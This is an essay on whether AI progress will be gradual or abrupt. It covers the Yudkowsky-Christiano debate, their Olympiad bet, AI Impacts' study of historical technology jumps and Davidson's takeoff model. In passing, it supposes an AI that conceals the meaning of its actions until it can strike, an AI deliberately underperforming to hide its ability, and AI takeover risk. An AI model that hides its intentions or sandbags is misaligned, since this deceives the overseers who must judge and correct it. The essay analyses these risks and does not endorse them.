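# Quantitative evidence on whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt

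## What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with large but partial effects on the world to AI that can do all cognitive work, and beyond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI to become far more capable in an abrupt step, with little economic effect beforehand. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a way to train AI from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects steep but continuous growth, in which weaker systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones exist. Yudkowsky first argued for an abrupt takeoff in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who favored the gradual view. Christiano defended the gradual view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", and debated Yudkowsky at length in late 2021.

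The dispute matters for safety because the speed of takeoff affects whether people will get a chance to learn from mistakes. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2022) explains that a gradual takeoff would let developers test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond, and involve governments before the situation becomes desperate. In an abrupt takeoff, developers would need to know in advance how to make AI do what they intend, and their theory would have to work without trial and error. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would use the warnings they got. In his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he predicted that operators who saw an early system avoiding actions they would object to would congratulate themselves on a well-behaved AI.

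People still disagree about takeoff speed, even as human-level AI has come to seem closer. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If so, their main disagreement with people who worry about AI risk is over takeoff speed.

### What "abrupt" and "slow" mean

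People use "abrupt" to mean several things. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure well above what its past trend predicted. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in level. Growth can also be extremely fast without either. A capability that doubles every six months rises about a thousandfold in five years while staying on its trend. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2023) describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden jumps in height.

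Christiano denies that AI will arrive as a sudden jump in usefulness, but he accepts that growth will accelerate and thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, is very likely. He and Yudkowsky both expect a break in the trend eventually, so observing one would not clearly favor either view.

"Slow" is also misleading. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares Christiano's usage with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate for Bostrom. Christiano also thinks a slower takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous because it treats the date of superintelligence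 (AI far beyond human ability) as fixed, when that date depends on who is right about how AI develops.

### Christiano's case

Christiano argues that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build than the full one. If the worse version is almost as valuable and many people are competing, somebody will build it first. Applied to AI, this means that a very powerful system will change the world a great deal before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one.

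Christiano's test for gradual progress uses gross world product, the world's total economic output in a year. He predicts that output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling has to finish first, because a four-year window that contained the one-year doubling would normally show a doubling too.

Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. When Alexander summarized the debate, output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. If output grew by 10, 20, 30 and 40% in successive years and then by 100%, it would have multiplied by 2.4 before the year of 100% growth, and Christiano would be right. If it grew by 5% a year for four years and then by 100%, it would have risen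 by only 22% beforehand, and he would be wrong.

Christiano's evidence is mostly historical. Alexander lists the comparisons Christiano favours as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, computers, ships and chess engines, all of which followed fairly regular curves. AI Impacts searched the record of past technologies for exceptions, and Christiano grants that nuclear weapons were a large one. But physicists could have given excellent reasons in advance to expect a jump in explosive power, and he has not heard comparably strong reasons for AI. He also grants that a neglected approach sometimes overtakes an established one very quickly. He expects this to become rarer as a field grows, because investors notice a promising rival well before it takes the lead.

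### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, in some sense, but he doesn't think it follows that this AI will have only slightly less impact. An earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas and still achieve far less than 95% of the result. He argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little new technique to what already existed, yet still broke the trend in Go performance. He also asked where one could find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

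Yudkowsky's central example is chimpanzees, which share nearly all of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. He also rescales the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans to the much shorter history of AI and gets about one year. He calls this comparison forced, but taken at face value, it would leave no time for a four-year doubling.

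Christiano replies that evolution selected for reproductive success, not for the ability to produce technology or science. A process can smoothly improve the trait it selects for while other traits change abruptly. Companies, by contrast, will optimize AI for usefulness at every stage, so he argues that they are unlikely to miss a simple change that would make a system ten times more useful.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are of little use because they are not general, and that evolution reached human generality by adding relatively few genes. He inferred that somewhere in the space of possible designs, you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". Developers might find such a spot before shallower AI has spread through the economy. He conceded that current training methods lean somewhat more towards gradual gains than evolution did, which weakens the analogy.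 Human evolution is evidence that a small change can produce a large step, but the chimpanzee case does not show how much economic change AI will cause before developers find such a step. Alexander concluded that the analogy deserves little weight.

Yudkowsky also argues that a small improvement can have an abrupt effect when it crosses a threshold. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor had an almost critical predecessor, perhaps an hour earlier, that produced no useful power. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it strikes, so a small gain in ability completely changes its behaviour. Regulation also makes the change more abrupt. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, which reduces the measured effect of weak AI,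 but they can't restrain a system strong enough to go around them.

Christiano thinks AI will cross any threshold of generality well before it becomes transformative, so the crossing itself will not be dramatic. He also expects systems of intermediate ability to take an intermediate amount of time to put to use. Neither answer covers an AI that deliberately performs below its ability. In that case, economic figures would understate what AI could do during exactly the period when underestimating it was dangerous.

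Yudkowsky would most like the argument to focus on self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recounts an argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil over Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. If the engineers were minds running a million times faster than human ones, a year of thinking would take them 31 seconds. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would still expect the next generation of chips to take a year and a half. He argues that the old rate reflected human researchers working at human speed, so it can't predict what happens once the researchers change. Christiano agrees that AI which develops better AI leads to runaway growth. He denies that this implies a jump, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

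Yudkowsky gives little weight to smooth curves because, he says, someone will always find, after the fact, a quantity that rose continuously. Alexander illustrates the point with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Yudkowsky also expects economic output to stay on trend until the world ends. Ordinary growth figures and steady benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence against his view, which makes it very hard to test in advance.

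### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky named three developments he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own. Average programmers would earn $10 million a year, someone would spend $10 trillion training a single model, and the world economy would double in four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much either, or a training run of that size until after humanity had already faced the main danger. He was happy to bet on growth, but saw that Yudkowsky had almost no way to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

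Yudkowsky and Christiano chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He estimated an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Using those figures, a gold would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, because he gave it twice the probability Christiano did. No gold would be only about an eighth of a bit of evidence for Christiano, who gave that outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%.

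In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes. Yudkowsky had won, though both men had thought this result unlikely.

The IMO gold settles little about takeoff, as Christiano had said in advance. AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and it had attracted too little money to test his claims about crowded and valuable fields. He said that a gold might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that he would move less if an AI could win only in some years and without solving the hardest problems. What happened fits the second case. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth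 was much harder than anything AI had solved. An AI system had also reached silver standard a year earlier, so a slightly worse version did come first. Christiano misjudged how soon gold would arrive, but that error doesn't show that progress is abrupt.

### Where the two stand in late 2026

Christiano expects continuous progress, but he is not an optimist. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his November 2026 lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of takeover over the same year looks more like 10% than 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*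 (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him naming the automation of AI research as his main short-term worry. Christiano also saw "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth", but in context he was talking about how well society would cope, not the shape of a capability curve.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 test. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, and a complete four-year doubling cannot fit into a single year. If superintelligence came on that schedule and soon doubled output within a year, the test would fail even if AI capability had never jumped off its trend. Christiano had always allowed for this possibility. Alexander reported in 2022 that Christiano gave fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

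It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's case requires an abrupt step. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a summary of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that human-level AI is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But the danger it describes comes from superintelligence with the wrong goals, built with roughly today's methods. That argument could still hold after a takeoff of several years if the methods had not improved enough by then.

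A year after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) looked back on coding agents that automated hours of work, an Anthropic model that could hack at the level of a nation state, and agents that broke into outside companies in July 2026. Weaker systems had given visible warnings, much as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had never ruled out such warnings, but he had doubted that people would respond to them well enough to matter.

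## AI Impacts' search for jumps in past technologies, 2015 to 2020

Christiano thinks AI will improve gradually because most technologies do. The rarer large jumps have been in other technologies, the more Yudkowsky has to explain why AI would be different. To find out how often jumps happen, four researchers at AI Impacts, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, collected historical records on subjects ranging from pyramids to superconductors. They published their results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last updated substantially in April 2020.

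### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt changes. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for a measure with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, they looked at the weight of cotton one person could process in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

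For each new data point, the researchers decided whether past progress looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by a constant percentage each year. They used the average yearly rate of past progress to calculate how many years of progress the new point represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

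Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once does not count as having jumped. The researchers also needed at least two earlier data points, so the first example of a new kind of technology could not count either.

AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equaled at least a hundred. Some past trends were too sparse or erratic to base predictions on, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend, and called it robust if it did. This step was necessary for cases like Columbus's second Atlantic crossing, which was so much faster than his first that AI Impacts measured a jump of 1,465 years, even though he had reached the Americas by accident the first time and on purpose the second.

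Nuclear weapons are the largest robust jump in the collection. Over roughly 1,000 years, explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT. If that growth was exponential, it averaged about 0.14% a year (ln 4 / 1,000). The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, or 2,250 times as powerful as the previous best explosives. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken about 5,600 years (ln 2,250 / (ln 4 / 1,000)). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years.

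This number is large in large part because explosives had been improving slowly. They had been getting better by only 0.14% a year, so an explosive twice as good as the best available one would have been a 500-year jump.

### What they found

The researchers found ten events that produced a large robust discontinuity. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust ones.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
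|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
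| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

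Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large robust discontinuity. The average trend had 0.001 of them per year, or about a 0.1% chance in any given year, but they were large enough to make up 14% of all progress in the average trend.

The 14% share of past progress that came from jumps is more useful for thinking about AI than the 0.1% yearly figure. The yearly figure comes mostly from fields that moved slowly for centuries, and AI may make the same amount of progress in a few years. The important question for takeoff is whether a particular level of ability, such as doing all cognitive work, will arrive as part of a jump, and the 14% figure is a rough guide to that. But it averages over very different cases. Most trends had no large robust discontinuity, and in those that did, such jumps supplied 38% of progress.

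### Where jumps happen

Jumps were most common in product features, the researchers' term for qualities that people want in a product but that are not its main purpose, such as a ship's size. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 substantial discontinuities each, counting both robust and non-robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends.

The *Great Eastern* fits Christiano's argument that competition over something valuable leaves little room for sudden leaps. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat, but it was not a much better way to make money from shipping, and it failed commercially. Its owners expected its first American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000.

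The contrast between 4.6 and 0.7 is less impressive than it looks. At least half of the 73 jumps in product features come from two subjects: the height of tall structures, which the researchers measured in four overlapping ways, and the size of Royal Navy ships, which they measured in two. Only three of the 38 trends tracked anything close to overall value. None of those three jumped, but in *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts' 2020 summary of the project, Grace notes that they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

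Nuclear weapons are a better-documented case in which a feature jumped but value for money did not. AI Impacts estimated that each additional early bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself had cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. Including development, the early bombs averaged $111,000 per ton. These figures are rough, and the TNT price covers only the explosive in a conventional bomb, but they don't suggest that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power cheaper. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an essay on the same question, also puts their wartime cost at about the same level as that of conventional explosives. However, it estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing, so the military situation changed within five years even without an initial jump in value.

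Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy is about a reactor becoming self-sustaining, not about the power of bombs. The jump in explosive power, the biggest in the collection, seems to have happened instead because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. It is therefore not much evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about thresholds.

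Transatlantic travel is better evidence for that claim. Airplanes improved steadily after 1903, but for years none could fly far enough to cross the ocean, so ships kept the speed record. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the best liner. Range had improved gradually, but once it was long enough for a crossing, more than a decade of gains in speed showed up in the record at once.

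Ballistic missiles made a jump in speed almost unavoidable, because they coast for most of their flight and so must be extremely fast to cross an ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the first intercontinental one, the Soviet R-7, at about 10,000 knots, while the previous record was 288 knots, set by an airplane. At under 2,314 knots, the R-7 would have been less than a 100-year jump, but it would have come down within 300 kilometers.

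Grace points out that people following rockets could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than airplane speeds. Both sides can cite these cases, since what mattered to governments changed abruptly, as Yudkowsky would expect, while the machines behind it improved gradually, as Christiano would. Gradual improvement in the underlying technology is therefore reassuring only if people know the threshold at which it will have abrupt effects.

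Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour each year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour each year after that.

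If this pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow. Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking, and part of it probably comes from the method. The researchers generally did not accept a faster rate as the new trend until its third data point. When progress sped up, they compared the first fast results with the old, slower rate, so those results could look like jumps even if only the rate had changed.

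### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their rates as a loose upper bound for technology in general. There is also some bias in the other direction, because they followed some trends only briefly and often had poor data from before 1800. The results also depend heavily on judgment. The researchers measured 39 large discontinuities but considered only 14 robust. Those 14 came from ten events, since one event can raise several measures. Grace expected further work to correct many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

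The choice of curve can matter even more, as the *Great Eastern* shows. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compared the ship with the trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. On an exponential trend, it was 416 years ahead in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. But the warships fit a hyperbola better, which is a curve that keeps accelerating until it reaches infinity on a particular date (around 1869 for cargo capacity). On hyperbolic trends, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead in capacity and 13 in weight.

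The hyperbola fitted to cargo capacity predicts ships of unlimited capacity by 1869, so on that measure no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early, however large it was. The fit therefore doesn't show that the ship was ordinary. In *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study, Nuño Sempere measured the ship's length instead and found that it was about 40 years early. Similarly, a finding of "no discontinuity" in AI is weak evidence that progress was gradual if the trend already curves toward infinity, because almost any advance would fit it.

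Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the ratings of the best chess programs rising so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. The jump happened when a new program and faster hardware arrived together.

The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labeling pictures and helped start the deep learning boom. It mislabeled 16.4% of images, while every team in the two previous years had mislabeled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three, four or six years ahead of the trend, depending on how one scales the error rate. But the contest had existed for only two years, so the trend rested on two data points. The lead falls short of the threshold but is large for such a young field.

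A ten-year threshold makes sense for bridges and explosives, but it is too long for a field as fast-moving as AI. If a measure doubles every six months, a ten-year jump is a single advance that multiplies it by about a million. A model two years ahead of that trend would be 16 times better than expected, and AI Impacts' method would not count it. Davidson's estimate of a 6% chance of a discontinuity uses the same threshold, so it also leaves out jumps of this size. The absence of substantial jumps in chess and image recognition is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot surprise people.

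### Whether AI is a special case

Even a perfect base rate from past technologies would not settle the dispute if AI differs from them in a way that makes jumps more likely. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), Grace reviewed eleven arguments for such a difference. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with roughly human-level general ability. She found the arguments "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

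One argument for a jump in AI progress is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it would make enormous progress in one step. Grace replied that jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. She would change her mind if she had strong reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

Another argument for a jump is that software is easy to copy, so once developers have built one AGI, they can soon run a huge number of them. Grace answered that this is true of every program. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can make an existing jump more important, but she did not see how it could create one.

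Grace also considered whether steady technical progress could suddenly become far more valuable at some threshold. She imagined guns that are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel faster than 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so value for money would not jump even if bullet speed did. The early cost of nuclear weapons fits this account. But the manufacturers in her example know about the threshold and spend accordingly, so her argument doesn't cover a threshold that AI developers cross unexpectedly.

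Several of these replies rely on jumps being rare, and Grace wrote them in 2018, before the study was complete. She had then verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, and the review describes the base rate as "extremely low". By 2020 she had concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common", which weakens those replies somewhat.

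Christiano can still point out that about two-thirds of the trends had no large robust discontinuity, even though the researchers were looking for discontinuities. Yudkowsky can answer that even a chance somewhat below 14% is too high to ignore when the result could be catastrophic, and that a jump may be only the start of much faster growth.

The historical record is least informative about the argument Yudkowsky cares about most, that AI will speed up its own development, because none of the technologies in the study did research to improve itself. Grace objected that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate the world. She said she would find the argument stronger if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth in intelligence.

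## Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI could take off

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, published Davidson's quantitative model of how AI could speed up its own development. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

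Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take organizations less than a year of engineering and reorganizing. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace the workers. Workers earn about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion a year, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year. These definitions describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

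### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's estimate divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap: how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows, where

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

"Software" here means the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling it makes every FLOP count double. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

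Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. He guessed that AI able to do everything would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He also thought 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run at the time, would not be enough to reach 20%. Together these guesses limit the gap to at most nine orders of magnitude.

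Within that limit, the evidence conflicts. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher. If that pattern held, a brain ten times bigger would score about 120 points higher, which Davidson thought would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger needs about 100 times the training compute, so on this estimate the gap is two orders of magnitude.

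The gap may also be small because the tasks within a job depend on each other. AI that can take over 20% of them without much reorganization may therefore be close to taking over the rest. But if the first 20% of tasks only require AI to think for a few seconds at a time and the others require months, training for the longer tasks could widen the gap to more than five orders of magnitude.

The brain comparison is probably the weakest of these, because it ranks all minds on a single scale. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that AI is already superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. AI could automate a fifth of the economy by doing the tasks it is good at, long before it could do everything people can.

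### From eight years to three

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple model, with no AI doing research | about 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, with no AI doing research | about 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model, with AI doing a growing share of research | about 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | about 3 |

In Davidson's simple model, the effective compute of the largest training run at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Part of that growth comes from giving a single run a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, and the other three take about eight years at the slower rate. The Full Takeoff Model adds complications, such as the delay between designing better chips and producing them, which raise the estimate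 to about 12 years.

AI that does some of the research shortens takeoff further. If AI automates a fraction x of tasks, Davidson calculates that output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. If x is 50%, people move to the remaining half of the tasks and can put twice as much work into each. AI at least keeps up on its half, so output at least doubles. As developers run more copies, AI output on the automated half grows far beyond what people used to produce, which can raise total output by up to another factor of four, making eight in total. The range is 1.25 to 2 when x is 20%, and 4 to 64 when x is 75%.

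The exponent of 3 is Davidson's guess about how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. He applies the same formula to research. As AI automates more research, hardware and algorithms improve faster, which brings the next level of automation sooner. This feedback loop cuts the 12 years to about five.

Developers have begun to publish rough counterparts to x. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Under Davidson's formula, that share would make research 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. But Claude led this work under human supervision, so the share it had fully automated was probably lower.

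To reflect his uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because he threw out inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In many runs AI also automated AI research earlier than other work. The figures leave out the runs, at least a tenth of the total, in which full automation had not arrived by 2100.

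The compute needed to train AI that can do everything was the most important input, followed by the size of the gap. Both are largely guesses. When Davidson lowered the typical training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff time fell to 1.7 years.

### Smooth by assumption

Davidson's model assumes continuous AI progress, so it can't resolve the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano over whether progress will be continuous. In every run, AI's abilities rise smoothly with effective compute, which rises smoothly with money and research. The model does show that smooth progress can be very fast. Even without a discontinuity, Davidson's companion post gives a 15% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 60% chance of one shorter than five years. He thinks Christiano argued well that takeoff would be continuous but concluded too quickly that it would also be slow.

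In a separate, tentative estimate, Davidson put about 6% on AI making more than ten years of progress at once somewhere near human level. AI Impacts uses the same ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. He found the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing, and it was not the main subject of his research. He then raised the chance of a takeoff under a year by about ten percentage points, to about 25%, mostly because of possible jumps. The increase exceeds 6 points, so he must have included smaller jumps or other causes. He also lengthened takeoffs by about 30% to allow for practical delays. His final median takeoff time was still three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

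If takeoff were continuous but lasted less than a year, most of Yudkowsky's practical concerns would still apply, even though Christiano would have been right about the shape of the curve.

### Christiano's test

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In Davidson's simulations, the median time for output to double fell from 8.4 years when full automation was five years away to 2.4 years when it was two years away and 0.7 years when it was one year away.

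A smooth curve through these figures, extended slightly, has a four-year doubling that ends about 1.6 years before full automation. The first one-year doubling lasts from about 1.8 to 0.8 years before full automation. The curve would pass a loose version of Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling does. It would narrowly fail a strict version, because the four-year doubling ends a few months after the one-year doubling begins.

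This result is too close to support either man's view. Davidson calculated each median separately, so the three figures may not occur together in any single simulation. The model also assumes no delay between developing AI and putting it to use, which Davidson says probably makes its growth rates too high.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives his own forecast of economic growth by comparing how long each doubling of output takes with how long the previous one took. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the last. Davidson expected growth to accelerate more sharply, with a couple of doublings taking only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and he gave a probability of more than 20% that at least one would take less than an eighth as long. By comparison, in the five doublings after 1913, the doubling time never fell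 by as much as half.

### What the model leaves out

Organizations take time to adopt new technology. Davidson expects this delay to be short in AI research and chipmaking, where it matters most for the model, because they face fewer regulations and fewer wary customers than other industries. He expects a long delay in the wider economy. In the companion post, he guesses that if AI does what people intend, they will take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%.

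Slow adoption could also make the visible change more abrupt, as Yudkowsky argued about regulation. Davidson gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. In that case, people would have little economic warning, even without a jump in capability.

The model also doesn't treat data as a separate input. Davidson says data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more of it. Patel and Han (2026) show in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that this omission is large. They trained small models using different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If that also holds for the largest models, how much AI speeds up progress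 will depend heavily on whether it can help produce better data.

Chess, Go and checkers programs took decades to improve from beginner to champion level, which makes a three-year takeoff across most of the economy look implausible. Davidson replies that people paid to do a job differ much less in ability than beginners and champions do. He adds that game programs attracted less investment and could not help improve themselves. He still considers this a very important question for further research.

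Davidson concedes that it is fairly arbitrary to start measuring takeoff when AI could automate 20% of tasks. With a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark the start, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. In practice, nobody can directly measure this percentage, so even during a takeoff people would find it hard to tell how far along they were.

Investment is another weak point. In the model, spending on AI speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because Davidson assumed that the world would then "wake up" to its potential. Epoch AI, which programmed the Full Takeoff Model and its online version, later built *GATE* (2025), in which investment depends on conditions in the simulated economy and is costly to expand quickly. But GATE also treats AI development as a matter of compute, so it doesn't independently test whether more compute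 brings smooth gains.

### Whether better software is enough

Building chip factories takes years, so the fastest takeoffs would have to come largely from better algorithms. Whether AI could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, but each further improvement is harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the added difficulty, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Davidson used 1.25 in 2023, though he called part of the data behind it shaky.

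Epoch AI's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measured returns in several kinds of software. The best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave an r of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This doesn't rule out a value above 1, and chess programs may be a poor guide to AI in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reviewed this evidence and found it inconclusive, but recommended preparing for returns high enough to sustain acceleration.

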